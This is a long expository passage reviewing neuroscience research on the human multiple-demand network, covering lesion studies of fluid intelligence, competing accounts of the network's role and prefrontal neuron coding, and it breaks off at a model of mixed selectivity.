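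The arithmetic contrast subtracts the response to a story instead of comparing two difficulties of one task, so it could favor regions that respond weakly to language. The researchers included it because earlier work had found that arithmetic strongly activates MD regions. The other two contrasts reduce this problem because an area had to respond to all three.

The result was an almost symmetrical network of 27 areas in each hemisphere. Ten of them form a core, which had the strongest activation and the strongest correlations with one another. The other 17 surround the core and respond less strongly. The activity forms nine separate patches. Six are spread across the lateral frontal cortex, the upper inner surface of the frontal lobe and the front of the insula. Two are in the parietal lobe, one on its outer surface and one on its inner, and the last is toward the back of the temporal lobe.

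All three contrasts activated the whole network, but each area had its own profile of stronger and weaker responses. These differences were statistically clear, which is easier to achieve with 449 people, but modest compared with the shared response. Assem and colleagues suggest that the areas differ because each receives different information through its own neighbors and connections, and that strong connections within the network let it combine that information.

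The network also extends below the cortex. Assem and colleagues found activity in the caudate, deep in each hemisphere, and in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping* divides the cerebellar part of the network into four regions, most of which form a shell around a central zone for social, linguistic and spatial functions.

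### The macaque comparison

Most recordings of single neurons in these regions come from macaque monkeys, so their relevance to the human MD network depends on whether macaques have a similar one. Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, directly compared the two species by scanning people and two macaques during similar maze tasks. Both species moved through the maze with their eyes. They first saw the goal, then at each step chose between two open locations, ideally the one closer to the goal. The control task required similar eye movements but had only one open location at each step and no goal to remember.

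In people, the maze activated the nine core patches. Activity also spread well beyond them, especially into the dorsal attention network, which Mione and colleagues associate with the spatial content of the maze. A version in which people used their hands gave very similar results, so the spread was not specific to eye movements.

The macaques' activity partly matched that of people. It rose on the upper inner surface of the frontal lobe, around the insula, in a small patch toward the back of the temporal lobe, and in the caudate and cerebellum. But in the lateral frontal cortex, the macaques had one large patch, mostly in the upper part, where people had several separate ones. Only one of the two macaques showed activity in the parietal lobe, and even with a lenient threshold the two had no parietal activity in common. The macaques also had a large patch in the cortex for touch and movement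 that people did not have.

With two animals, it is hard to tell a difference between species from a difference between individuals. The experiment also used a single task, so it alone can't show that the macaque regions respond to many kinds of demand. Mione and colleagues rely on earlier macaque studies for that, in which switching between tasks, or looking away from a target instead of toward it, activated some of the same regions. The evidence supports a comparable network in macaques but not a one-to-one match between its parts and those of the human network, so a neuron recorded in the macaque's lateral frontal cortex may have no exact human equivalent.

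### Sharp borders

The lateral frontal cortex is also where researchers have disagreed most about specialization. In one influential model, information of every kind converges there, which allows it to direct the specialized regions behind it. Patricia Goldman-Rakic and colleagues proposed instead that its parts specialize in different kinds of information through their connections with different regions further back.

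DiNicola, Sun and Buckner (2023), in *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual respond differentially*, found support for both models in different patches of the same cortex. They scanned nine people repeatedly and mapped each person's networks from 42 minutes of signal recorded while the person looked at a cross. From these maps they identified three neighboring regions in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe. They then compared how the regions responded to tasks that were not used to draw the borders.

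One region belongs to a frontoparietal network that corresponds to the MD network. Its activity rose when people went from a 0-back to a 2-back task, whether the task used letters, faces, scenes or words. Two neighboring regions barely responded to the extra load. One is linked to the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, and became active when people remembered their past or imagined their future. Its response depended on how much a question led people to construct a mental scene. The other is part of the language network and responded to sentences.

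The scene region is small, and DiNicola and colleagues warn that researchers can easily confuse it with the larger control region beside it. Averaging across people would probably hide it. The study had only nine participants, but the researchers collected almost 38 minutes of memory-task data from each person and found the separation within individuals, so the result does not depend on pooling data across participants.

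The mixture of language and domain-general tissue in Broca's area is one instance of a pattern that recurs in other parts of the cortex. Du, DiNicola and colleagues (2024), in *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals*, mapped networks in 15 people, each scanned in 8 to 11 sessions, after developing the method on two people scanned 31 times each. In several zones of the cortex, they found two candidate control regions beside the same three types of specialized region, one for language, one for social reasoning, and one for spatial and personal memory. Based on their visual and auditory maps, Assem and colleagues suggest that specialized regions exchange information with the control regions next to them. Proximity is consistent with this idea, but it does not show which way information flows.

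### What the network does during reading and listening

Several researchers have proposed that the MD network helps with language comprehension, because comprehension draws on memory and prediction. Many language experiments have found activity in or near the network.

Diachek, Blank and colleagues (2020), in *The Domain-General Multiple Demand (MD) Network Does Not Support Core Aspects*, suspected that this activity came from the tasks experimenters add. They combined 30 experiments on words and sentences, with 481 people and 678 scanning sessions. In 17 of the experiments, participants had to do something with what they read or heard, such as answer a question or judge whether a sentence was plausible. In the other 13, they only read or listened, sometimes pressing a button to show they were awake.

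The MD network responded more strongly in the experiments with a task. During passive comprehension, its activity was often no higher than when people looked at a cross, while the language network responded strongly. The MD network also responded more to lists of unconnected words than to sentences, whereas the language network responded more to sentences. If the MD network helped to assemble the meaning of sentences, it should have responded more to sentences than to lists, because the words in a list don't combine into a larger meaning.

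The 30 experiments differed in their participants and materials as well as their tasks, so the comparison was indirect. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) had the same people do different tasks. Each of the 52 participants read twelve-word sentences and lists of nonwords under three to five of six conditions. Two conditions required only a button press. In two others, participants judged whether a word had appeared in the sentence, and in the easy version a matching word was always the last one. The remaining two required deeper reading, with participants either answering a question about the sentence or judging whether its content was positive or negative.

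In all six conditions, the contrast between sentences and nonwords identified the same language voxels in a given person. The language network responded strongly to sentences throughout, and somewhat more strongly when the task concerned meaning. The MD network responded to both sentences and nonwords when there was a task, and its activity rose with the task's demands. Gao and colleagues conclude that the language network extracts information from the text while the MD network determines the response that the task requires. Their experiment supports the claim about the language network more directly than the claim about the MD network, because activity that rises with a task could reflect remembering the instructions or concentrating harder rather than choosing a response.

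Comprehension also varies in difficulty from word to word, even when there is no task. *Incremental Language Comprehension Difficulty Predicts Activity in the Language Network* (Wehbe, Blank and colleagues, 2021) found that moment-to-moment difficulty predicted activity in the language network and the matching areas of the right hemisphere, but found no such link in the MD network.

The MD network does become active in some cases of passive comprehension. Tuckute and colleagues list speech in noise, accented speech, and a language the listener only partly knows. These cases, like the sped-up reading in their own experiment, make it harder to identify the words, and the activity they produce does not show whether comprehension needs the network.

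### Difficulty that mostly bypasses the network

If the MD network responded to difficulty as such, two equally hard tasks would activate it equally. *Distinct Neural Correlates of Linguistic and Non-Linguistic Demand* tests this with 20 people who compared pairs of items. In the language task, they decided whether two words belong together, with easy pairs such as "rabbit" and "carrot" and hard ones such as "decree" and "edict". In the other task, they decided whether two strings of unfamiliar symbols were identical. Non-identical strings differed in every symbol in the easy version and in only one in the hard version.

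The researchers adjusted the difficulty of the hard word pairs during the scan. If a person's accuracy was more than five percentage points higher on the hard words than on the hard symbols, the program switched to rarer and more abstract words. If it was more than five points lower, the program switched to easier ones. Going from easy to hard had a similar effect on accuracy and speed in both tasks.

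Harder symbols activated the usual MD regions. Harder word pairs affected those regions much less, and affected the parts that belong to the dorsal attention network least of all. The harder word pairs mainly raised activity in language regions, most strongly in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area. Unlike the harder symbols, they also activated the corresponding area on the right side of the brain.

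This result qualifies the claim that almost any demanding task activates the MD network. The claim holds for most tasks researchers have tried, but a task can become harder for people while most of the additional work happens in a specialized network. Deduction is another exception, because making it harder did not raise MD activity in the experiments by Kean and colleagues. An artificial network could likewise process a harder input without increasing the work of its general part.

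The comparison covers only one kind of linguistic difficulty, finding a relation between word meanings. *A middle ground where executive control meets semantics* used a similar design, in which people found the odd one out among four items, either by meaning or by visual and spatial features. It reports that the regions for controlling the use of meaning are "topographically sandwiched" between the MD network and the default mode network. That would place some control processes outside the MD network but next to it. However, the hard versions of the two tasks did not slow people equally, so part of the difference between the maps could come from unequal difficulty.

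### One network or several

Researchers use many names for roughly this set of regions. Fedorenko lists "task-positive network", "cognitive control network" and "fronto-parietal attention network" among them, and notes that the boundaries vary with the name. Some researchers think these differences are real and that the MD network is several networks that tend to work at the same time.

Much of the evidence for dividing these regions into separate systems comes from correlations between signals in the resting brain. One such analysis divided the regions for cognitive control into three networks. The frontoparietal network includes lateral frontal and parietal regions, the cingulo-opercular network includes the anterior cingulate and tissue near the insula, and the dorsal attention network includes regions that direct attention in space. Another proposal separates a system that adjusts control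 from moment to moment from one that maintains it throughout a task. Other proposals assign functions to single regions, such as suppressing responses to the right inferior frontal gyrus or detecting conflict to the anterior cingulate.

Task experiments support some of these divisions. The ten core areas all belong to the frontoparietal network, while the weaker areas around them extend into other networks. The maze strongly activated the dorsal attention network, but harder word pairs had the least effect on the MD regions in that network. Du and colleagues found that networks closer to the sensory and motor cortex responded when a rare target appeared, which suggests that these networks help people notice important events. Both of the study's candidate control networks responded to memory load with several kinds of material.

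Diachek and colleagues treat the MD regions as one system because their signals rise and fall together both at rest and during tasks, and because people who have a large response in one region tend to have large responses in the others. They accept that the system may have subdivisions. Fedorenko and colleagues add that many kinds of difficulty can activate every part of the extended MD network, even in simple tasks that involve little planning, which is a problem for theories that give each region a single job. They also point to the common statistical mistake of concluding that two regions differ because a contrast is significant in only one of them. Researchers have to compare the regions directly to show a difference.

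Resting scans alone cannot show how many networks there are. Du and colleagues, for example, chose 15 networks before their program assigned each piece of cortex to one, and they had used 10 in earlier work. A stricter test counts two networks as separate if some demand raises activity in one much more than in the other. The dorsal attention network passes fairly well, because spatial tasks engage it strongly and difficult word meanings hardly engage it at all. The evidence for dividing the frontoparietal core is weaker, since its areas differ only modestly in which tasks activate them most. The core is therefore the best candidate for a domain-general part of the brain, while activity in the areas around it varies more with the content of the task.

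## Whether the multiple-demand network solves problems or controls other regions

Activity in the MD network rises as most tasks get harder, but this does not show whether the network solves problems itself or organizes the work of other regions that do. Researchers have developed three main accounts, which predict similar results for most scans but differ on what happens inside the network.

According to the *solver account*, the network computes the solutions to new problems. Other regions supply the material, such as the shapes on a page, and the network finds the rule that connects them and applies it. If it found the rule by testing candidates and keeping the best fit, it would come close to the definition of an optimizer.

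John Duncan's *assembly account* divides behavior into attentional episodes, short steps that each require a few pieces of information in the right relation. To pour tea, for example, a person has to pick out the kettle and the cup from everything else on the table, and treat the kettle as the thing to lift and the cup as the target. On this account, the MD network selects the information each step needs and binds each piece to its role, while specialized regions recognize the objects and move the hand. Assem and colleagues, who include Duncan, propose that the MD regions do this for cognitive operations in general. Duncan's group compares attentional episodes to a parent helping a child with a complex activity by focusing the child's attention on useful parts of it.

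The *routing account* goes back to Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen, who argued in 2001 that the prefrontal cortex holds a person's current goals and uses them to bias activity elsewhere in the brain. Their main example was the Stroop test, in which people name the ink color of a word such as "green" printed in red. Years of reading have made the pathway from the written word to speech stronger than the pathway from ink color to speech, but the goal of naming the ink strengthens the weaker pathway enough to determine the response. On this account, regions outside the prefrontal cortex perceive the color and produce its name. In 2013 Michael Cole and colleagues added evidence from scans of people doing 64 different tasks. The frontoparietal network's correlations with the rest of the brain changed more between tasks than those of other networks, and the researchers could identify the current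 task from the pattern of correlations. They called regions with this property flexible hubs.

The assembly and routing accounts both place most of the computing outside the MD network. In the assembly account, the network binds the parts of a step together, so it needs a combined description of the step, including which object matters and in what role. In the routing account, it needs only the goal and the ability to strengthen some pathways over others.

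### One puzzle under each account

A matrix puzzle has eight figures in a three-by-three grid, and the person chooses the missing ninth from several options. Suppose the top row contains circles, the middle row squares and the bottom row triangles. Each row has one shape in its left cell, two in the middle cell and three in the right cell. The shading runs white, gray, black in the top row and gray, black, white in the middle row. The bottom row has black, then white, then the empty cell. Each shade appears once per row, so the answer is three gray triangles.

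If the multiple-demand network solves the puzzle itself, the visual regions send it information about the shapes, numbers and shades. It identifies the rules that the number rises by one from cell to cell, the shape stays the same along a row, and no shade repeats within a row. Then it applies these rules to the empty cell. Other regions find the matching option and control the button press.

If the multiple-demand network assembles answers from the work of other regions, it first isolates one feature, such as number, from a display that combines number, shape and shading. Regions that represent quantity register the series one, two, three. The network attaches "three" to the empty cell, then repeats the process for shape and shading. Each step is easy, and the difficulty lies in separating the features and keeping three partial answers attached to the same cell.

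If the network is a router, it holds the goal of completing the pattern and strengthens the pathway from the regions that represent quantity to those that choose a response. It also has to weaken habitual choices, such as picking the option that looks like the figure next to the gap. When the person switches from number to shape, the network changes which regions communicate.

| Account | What the MD network supplies | Likely error after damage to it |
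|---|---|---|
| Solver | the rules and the answer | The person cannot find a rule, even when only one feature varies. |
| Assembly | the division into parts and the combination of partial answers | The person can find each rule separately but forgets the shading and picks three black triangles. |
| Routing | the goal and the choice of pathways | The person falls back on habit and picks two white triangles, the figure next to the gap. |

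### Brain damage and fluid intelligence

All three accounts predict that damage to the MD network lowers fluid intelligence. *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage within frontal and parietal cortex* (Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, 2010) studied 80 people with brain injuries. The amount of damage to the frontal or parietal lobes, but not the temporal lobes, predicted how much fluid intelligence people lost. But MD tissue lies beside language tissue in the frontal and parietal lobes, so the loss could have come from damage to language regions.

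Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, returned to the same 80 patients to separate the two. They had no scans of the patients' own MD and language regions from before the injury, so they used maps from healthy people. The MD map came from 63 people who did the grid memory task, and the language map from 220 people who did the reading localizer. Each map gives, for every voxel, the proportion of people who showed the effect there. The researchers then weighted each patient's lesion by the map:

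$$V_{\text{MD}} = c \sum_i \ell_i \, p_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is 1 if the lesion includes voxel $i$ and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the proportion of healthy people whose voxel $i$ belonged to the MD network, and $c$ is the volume of one voxel. A lesion gets a high score if it destroys a lot of tissue that probably belonged to the MD network. The same formula with the language map gives a language score.

The researchers also estimated how much fluid intelligence each patient had lost. They predicted each person's original scores on two timed puzzle tests from age and a reading test that estimates intelligence before an injury, then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones. For comparison, they used a verbal fluency test, in which people name as many words as they can that begin with a given letter, and removed the part of the score that fluid intelligence explained.

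| Damage score | Correlation with change in fluid intelligence | Correlation with verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| MD network | −0.304 (p = 0.003) | 0.171 (p = 0.066) |
| Language network | 0.043 (p = 0.351) | −0.275 (p = 0.007) |

Greater MD damage was associated with a greater loss of fluid intelligence, and greater language damage with lower verbal fluency. Lesion size alone cannot explain this double dissociation. The fluid intelligence result also held, with a correlation of −0.341, when the researchers built the MD map from the seven tasks of Fedorenko and colleagues.

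The correlations are modest, however, and the value of −0.304 means that the MD score accounts for only about 9% of the variance between patients. Among the 44 patients with frontal damage only, the correlation was −0.258 and barely significant (one-tailed p = 0.046). The study shows that moderate damage to language regions does not predict a loss of fluid intelligence. It cannot show what happens when someone loses language altogether, because Woolgar and colleagues excluded patients with overt aphasia.

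### A dispute over location

Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, tested a larger group with 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard set of matrix puzzles. The group consisted of 227 patients, most with a stroke or a tumor, and 165 healthy people.

| Group | Average score out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8.67 |
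| Left frontal damage | 7.71 |
| Right frontal damage | 6.49 |
| Left damage outside the frontal lobe | 8.00 |
| Right damage outside the frontal lobe | 8.14 |

Patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, and those with right frontal damage did worst. Patients with damage elsewhere did not differ reliably from healthy people, which counts against any theory that gives the parietal lobes as large a role in fluid intelligence as the frontal lobes.

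The researchers then compared the scores of patients whose lesions touched the MD network with those of patients whose lesions did not, and found no significant difference. The percentage of a lesion that lay within the network did not predict the score either. They also disputed the earlier evidence from Woolgar and colleagues. In that study's frontal group, the link between MD damage and the score lost its significance once the analysis accounted for damage outside the MD regions. The parietal group showed a strong correlation of −0.65, but only nine patients had damage limited to the parietal lobes. In the 20 parietal patients of Cipolotti and colleagues, the correlation was −0.063.

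This evidence against the MD network is weaker than it first appears. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no MD damage, so comparing them with the other 153 had little power to detect a difference. The percentage of a lesion that lies within the network is also a poor guide to the amount of damage, because a small lesion and a large one can both lie half within the network, although the large one destroys far more of it. Woolgar and colleagues instead used a score that rises with the amount of MD tissue lost. Cipolotti and colleagues concede that their result does not rule out the MD proposal.

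When they entered each part of the MD network separately, one part on the right side of the frontal lobe did predict the score. Their main analysis also implicated the right middle and inferior frontal gyri, parts of which belong to the MD network. Because strokes tend to destroy neighboring areas together, a simple map can link a deficit to an area that lies next to the one responsible. To avoid this, the researchers recorded separately which voxels tended to be damaged together and how badly patients with that damage performed.

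*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) reports on 241 patients whose general intelligence the researchers estimated from many tests. Deficits were associated with damage to a limited frontal and parietal network, including the front tip of the frontal lobe and the white matter tracts that connect regions. Because damaged tracts can disconnect intact regions, this finding fits the assembly and routing accounts particularly well. It does not exclude the account in which the network solves problems itself, since that network would also need input from other regions.

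Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. In an earlier, smaller study, Cipolotti's group found that only right frontal damage significantly impaired matrix puzzles, while only left frontal damage impaired a verbal test of fluid intelligence. If a single system solved every kind of problem, damage to either side should impair performance on both tests. However, *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, by an overlapping group, found no significant difference between left and right frontal patients on its test of fluid intelligence. The lesion evidence therefore supports a role for the frontal part of the MD network but is divided about the parietal part. It also does not show which operation the patients have lost.

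### Failing at easy tasks

Patients with major frontal lobe damage often fail at tasks that contain no problem to solve. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes goal neglect, in which patients break the rules of a task even though they understand them and may be able to repeat them correctly. This failure is hard to explain if the MD network only solves hard problems, because the patient already has the solution. Both other accounts predict it. An understood rule has no effect if nothing assembles it into the current step, or if it does not bias the pathway from seeing to acting.

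A milder version occurs in healthy people. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* describes an experiment in which people looked for targets under several independent rules, only one of which applied at a time. Adding rules did not make any moment of the task more complex, but people with lower fluid intelligence performed worse as the number of rules grew, and their MD regions responded less to the events that mattered for the current rule. The researchers attribute this to a weaker ability to focus on each part of a complex task in turn. Memory limits could also explain it, since people still had to remember all the rules.

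In 2017, Duncan and colleagues tested the assembly account more directly with altered matrix puzzles. They made the parts trivially easy and reduced the demands on memory and speed, so that the only remaining difficulty was dividing the puzzle into parts. People with low fluid intelligence still did badly, but they improved greatly when the layout separated the parts for them. In the triangle example, such a layout would show number, shape and shading in three separate grids. A new layout would not much help a person who could not discover rules, because the rules stay the same. This is the best behavioral evidence for the assembly account, but it concerns fluid intelligence and applies to the MD network only through the evidence that the two are related.

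In *Activity in the Fronto-Parietal Multiple-Demand Network is Robustly Associated with Individual Differences*, Assem, Blank and colleagues use brain scans to link the strength of people's MD activity to their fluid intelligence and working memory. This link does not favor any one account of the network, because people would score higher whether their MD network was better at solving, assembling or routing.

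### Physical and social problems

If the multiple-demand network solves every new problem, it should also solve problems about objects and people. In *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations*, Kean, Fung and colleagues scanned 40 people who watched videos of unstable towers of yellow and blue blocks. The floor under each tower was half red and half green. In the physics task, people judged whether more blocks would land on the red or green half if the tower fell. In the control task, they judged whether the same tower had more yellow or blue blocks. Earlier work had matched the difficulty of the two tasks.

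The physics task produced stronger responses than the color task in 19 areas, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes. Of the 40 participants, 29 also did the grid memory task that identifies MD regions. The MD regions responded a little more to physics than to color, but the difference was significantly smaller than in the physical-reasoning areas. The overlap was larger in the other direction, with most groups of physical-reasoning areas responding more to the harder memory task than to the easier one. In all but one group, the harder memory task produced at least as strong a response as the physics task.

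The researchers also compared detailed activity maps. Each person's physics map correlated at 0.33 on average with a group map for physics and at 0.08 with a group map for the MD network. Memory maps correlated at 0.43 with the MD map and at 0.08 with the physics map. The physics comparison has a small bias because the researchers built the physics group map from the same 40 people, but this probably cannot account for so large a gap. They also identified the MD network with a single memory task, so part of the gap may reflect the difference between remembering locations and imagining a fall.

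Kean and colleagues conclude that physical reasoning does not rely only on the abstract representations of the MD network, and that it probably uses knowledge specific to the physical world. This is evidence against the idea that the MD network solves every kind of problem, but the network may still be active when people predict where blocks will fall. If it selects the tower, holds the question in memory and links the judgment to the right button, it does so in both the physics and color tasks, so subtracting the color task removes that activity. The result therefore matches the assembly and routing accounts, which predict that specialized areas do most of the physics computation and that both tasks share the same coordination.

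Social reasoning is an even clearer case because it has its own network. Among 21 people who also did the false-belief localizer, Kean and colleagues found almost no overlap between the areas for physical reasoning and those for social reasoning, even though working out where blocks will land and working out what someone believes both require inference.

Evidence from formal logic weakens the narrower claim that the MD network solves only abstract problems, such as matrix puzzles, for which no specialized region exists. The network responded strongly when people searched for rules that transform one list of numbers into another, but it did not respond more to hard deductions than to easy ones. If it solved abstract problems in general, it should have responded more to the hard deductions too. The network could still solve problems with numbers and patterns but not deductions, though there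 would need to be a reason for that boundary.

### Activity that falls when a demanding task begins

Gezici, Oymagil and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions*, found a general demand that lowers activity in the network. They distinguish starting a task from doing it. Before a person starts a long sequence of steps, the brain has to set up some plan or program to organize them. Longer and more complex sequences take longer to start, even when the first step is no harder than the rest.

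The delay in starting an episode differs from the delay caused by ordinary difficulty. In an earlier experiment, people grouped a uniform series of trials into episodes of about four. They took about 150 milliseconds longer on the first trial of each episode than on the others, but made no more mistakes on it. Trials that required switching rules or suppressing a habit were only 50 to 100 milliseconds slower, but people made significantly more mistakes on them.

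In one task from the 2026 study, 24 people heard letters and compared each with the previous one or the one three places back. In another, 30 people felt pairs of raised shapes with their fingers and judged which was larger. In both, people learned whether a block would be easy or hard and pressed a button to begin. Across four scanning experiments, starting a more demanding episode lowered activity in many regions, including the same MD regions that become more active once a difficult task is under way. In one experiment, the researchers increased the memory load on the first step, which would normally raise MD activity, to test whether the lowering effect at the start was stronger. In a fifth experiment, Gezici and colleagues measured pupils, which usually widen during mental effort, and found that they narrowed when people were setting up more demanding programs.

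For two of the experiments, the statistical model had one term for the start of a block and another for its whole duration. If activity in a hard block builds up slowly, the block's average overstates the early activity, so the term for the start can come out negative. The pupil measurements do not depend on that model, so they independently support a real difference between starting a block and doing it. The meaning of a falling signal is also uncertain, since Epp and colleagues found that falls in signal came with almost no change in oxygen use.

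If the finding holds, the assembly account has the most difficulty explaining it, because a network that binds pieces together seems like it should be most active when a complex task is being set up. The finding also seems to conflict with a result in which sustained activity in these regions increased as people received new task instructions, which *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* describes. Supporters of the assembly account can reply that the network assembles one step at a time, while something else prepares the plan for the whole sequence. The routing account could treat the fall in activity as a reset. Gezici and colleagues note that switching to a new rule normally slows people down, but that the slowdown disappears when the switch coincides with the start of a new episode. That would make sense if starting an episode cleared the previous pathways. Neither reply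 has been tested directly yet. The solver account has no obvious explanation for the fall, although it does not require activity to rise before there is a problem to solve.

### Intelligence without a central region

All three accounts assume that one network makes a special contribution to intelligence. In *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences in human intelligence test performance*, Soreq, Violante and colleagues (2021) question this assumption. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general ability called *g*. Early in the twentieth century, Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small components of the mind, and that two tests correlate because they share some of them.

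A simple model shows why this is enough. Suppose that each person has a different strength in each component, that the strengths are independent and equally variable, and that a test score is the sum of the strengths of the components it uses. If test $i$ uses the set of components $S_i$, the correlation between two tests is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{\sqrt{|S_i|\,|S_j|}}$$

where the vertical bars count the components in a set. If a mind has ten components and every test uses six of them, any two tests share at least two, so every pair correlates at 0.33 or more. All the tests then correlate positively, but no component is a general ability.

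Soreq and colleagues replaced Thomson's components with connections between brain regions. On their theory, each task uses its own combination of regions, and the regions that researchers call domain-general take part in many combinations. The cortex forms a continuum, from regions that take part in nearly every combination to regions that take part in few, such as those for movement. No boundary separates the MD network from the rest of the cortex.

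The evidence comes from the same 60 people whose activity maps overlapped so heavily across 12 parts of an intelligence test. The researchers trained a program on scans of three quarters of them, then had it identify which part of the test each of the remaining people was doing from their scans. When it used both activity and changes in the connections between regions, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Connections were more informative than activity alone. Using connections, the program scored 69% with the whole cortex but 43% with only the regions that were active in all 12 parts. Even the most general regions therefore behaved differently from task to task, but much of what distinguished the tasks lay outside them.

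The theory also predicts that similar tests should use similar regions. The researchers estimated how similar the tests were from the scores of more than 60,000 people in earlier online studies, and found a correlation of 0.63 between this similarity and the overlap in activity maps. The program also classified the scans of high performers more accurately than those of low performers, which suggests that people who do well come closer to the configuration suited to each task.

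These results count against the idea that the MD network does the same thing in every task, but they do not distinguish the sampling theory from the assembly and routing accounts. A program could also identify the task if the network assembled the pieces of each step, because it would hold different contents for each test. The same is true if the network acted as a router, because it would connect different regions. Some of the program's success may also come from differences in what people see and how they respond, which the researchers expected to contribute.

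The sampling theory is consistent with the lesion evidence. It predicts that damage to a region lowers performance on the tests that use it. Since most tests use MD regions, this explains why MD damage reduces fluid intelligence without assuming that the network has a special function. Damage to a region that only a few tests use should lower performance on those few. The double dissociation in the patients of Woolgar and colleagues fits this prediction, because language damage affected verbal fluency and not the puzzles. However, the theory describes which regions join in each task without explaining how the brain chooses the right combination. If a limited set of regions makes that choice, the theory leads back to something like the routing account.

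Finer maps support the same conclusion. Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues (2024), in *Basis of executive functions in fine-grained architecture of cortical and subcortical human brain networks*, scanned 37 people doing three control tasks in one session: an n-back memory task, a task with changing rules, and a task that sometimes required people to withhold a response. All three activated the nine MD patches in individual people, but each shifted the activity toward a different neighboring network. For example, the memory task shifted it toward the default mode network, and the changing rules shifted it toward the dorsal attention network. The strongest activity often lay at the border between MD areas and the neighboring network. The researchers suggest that specialized areas recruit the MD areas next to them, so each task would use its own combination of areas while sharing a common core.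 The direction of influence is still a guess.

### An experiment that could decide

Most experiments vary overall difficulty, and all three accounts predict more MD activity for harder puzzles. Separating the accounts requires matrix puzzles that differ in one kind of difficulty at a time. One set would hide an obscure rule in a single feature, so that the rule is hard to find but there is nothing to divide. Another would combine several obvious rules, so that the only difficulty is dividing the puzzle. The last would use one obvious rule but require a response that goes against habit, such as choosing the option that breaks the pattern.

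If the MD network is a solver, activity should rise most for the obscure rule, and patients with MD damage should fail on that rule even with the easiest layout. If it is an assembler, activity should rise with the number of parts, and separating the parts on the page should restore most of the patients' performance. If it is a router, patients should struggle most when the response goes against habit, however few parts the puzzle has. The patient group would need enough people without MD damage, which the study by Cipolotti and colleagues lacked, and scores for the amount of MD tissue lost. Results might also differ across the network, since each account could be right about a different part.

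Researchers could also briefly disturb the network in healthy people with magnetic pulses while recording from the regions that represent number, shape and shading. Suppose a participant wrongly picks three black triangles instead of gray ones. On the assembly account, the regions for shading may still register that gray is missing, but nothing attaches "gray" to the empty cell. On the routing account, the representation of shading should be weaker because the network no longer gives it priority. On the solver account, the visual regions should represent all eight figures normally, but no part of the brain should represent gray as the answer. The pulses reach only the surface of the brain, and the rest of the network might compensate for one disturbed patch, so a negative result would be hard to interpret, unlike a clear difference in what the specialized regions still represent.

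## How prefrontal neurons serve many tasks

A voxel pools too many cells to show whether the same neurons in the MD network serve every task or each task has its own. Electrodes can record single neurons, and most of the evidence comes from recordings in monkey prefrontal cortex.

### Neurons that change with the task

John Duncan proposed in 2001 that many prefrontal neurons have no permanent specialty. According to his *adaptive coding* hypothesis, the current task shapes what a neuron responds to, so a cell that distinguishes red from green in one task may distinguish left from right in the next. *Adaptive coding in the human brain* contrasts this idea with a model in which different demands engage different regions, arranged from the back of the prefrontal cortex to the front.

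*Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* (Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which monkeys saw pairs of pictures. A cue on each trial showed them whether to respond when the pictures were similar or when they were different. Some frontal neurons distinguished individual pictures, but many more distinguished the two rules.

In 2001 David Freedman, Earl Miller and colleagues trained monkeys to sort computer-generated animals that blended cats with dogs. Many prefrontal neurons responded by category. Their responses to a 60% dog blend were closer to their responses to a pure dog than to a 60% cat blend, although the two blends looked more alike. After the researchers retrained one monkey to divide the same pictures along different boundaries, its prefrontal neurons distinguished the new categories instead of the old ones. Electrodes do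 not stay on one cell through weeks of training, so the experiment shows that the population changed but not that any particular neuron did.

Wael Asaad and colleagues avoided this problem by recording from the same neurons while monkeys alternated between tasks. In one task a shape was a sample to match later, and in another it was a signal to look in a learned direction. *Non-overlapping sets of neurons encode behavioral response determinants across different tasks* describes one group of neurons that distinguished the shapes in the same way in both tasks, and others whose activity depended on the task. The article also reports a new experiment on the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex. Monkeys needed a location and a rule for turning it into an action, and the two tasks differed only in which of these came first. Even so, single neurons had different roles in the two tasks.

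Adaptive coding therefore describes some prefrontal neurons better than others. It also leaves open what changes when a neuron adapts. Suppose a neuron responds to red during a color task but not during a shape task. Its tuning seems to change with the task, but it could instead have a fixed response to the combination of red and the color task. Researchers call this kind of response *mixed selectivity*.

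### The smallest example

In the experiment with pairs of pictures, two yes-or-no facts determine whether the monkey should respond. Let $s$ be 1 when the pictures match and 0 when they differ. Let $c$ be 1 when the cue asks for a response to different pictures and 0 when it asks for a response to matching ones. The monkey should respond when exactly one of $s$ and $c$ is 1.

| $s$ | $c$ | $s \cdot c$ | $s + c - 2sc$ | Correct action |
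|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | hold still |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | respond |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | respond |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | hold still |

In a simple model, a neuron's firing rate is

$$r = \alpha s + \beta c + \gamma\, sc$$

A neuron with only $\alpha$ or only $\beta$ has pure selectivity. A neuron with both has linear mixed selectivity, because it adds the two effects. If $\gamma$ is not zero, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, and its response to the pictures depends on the cue.

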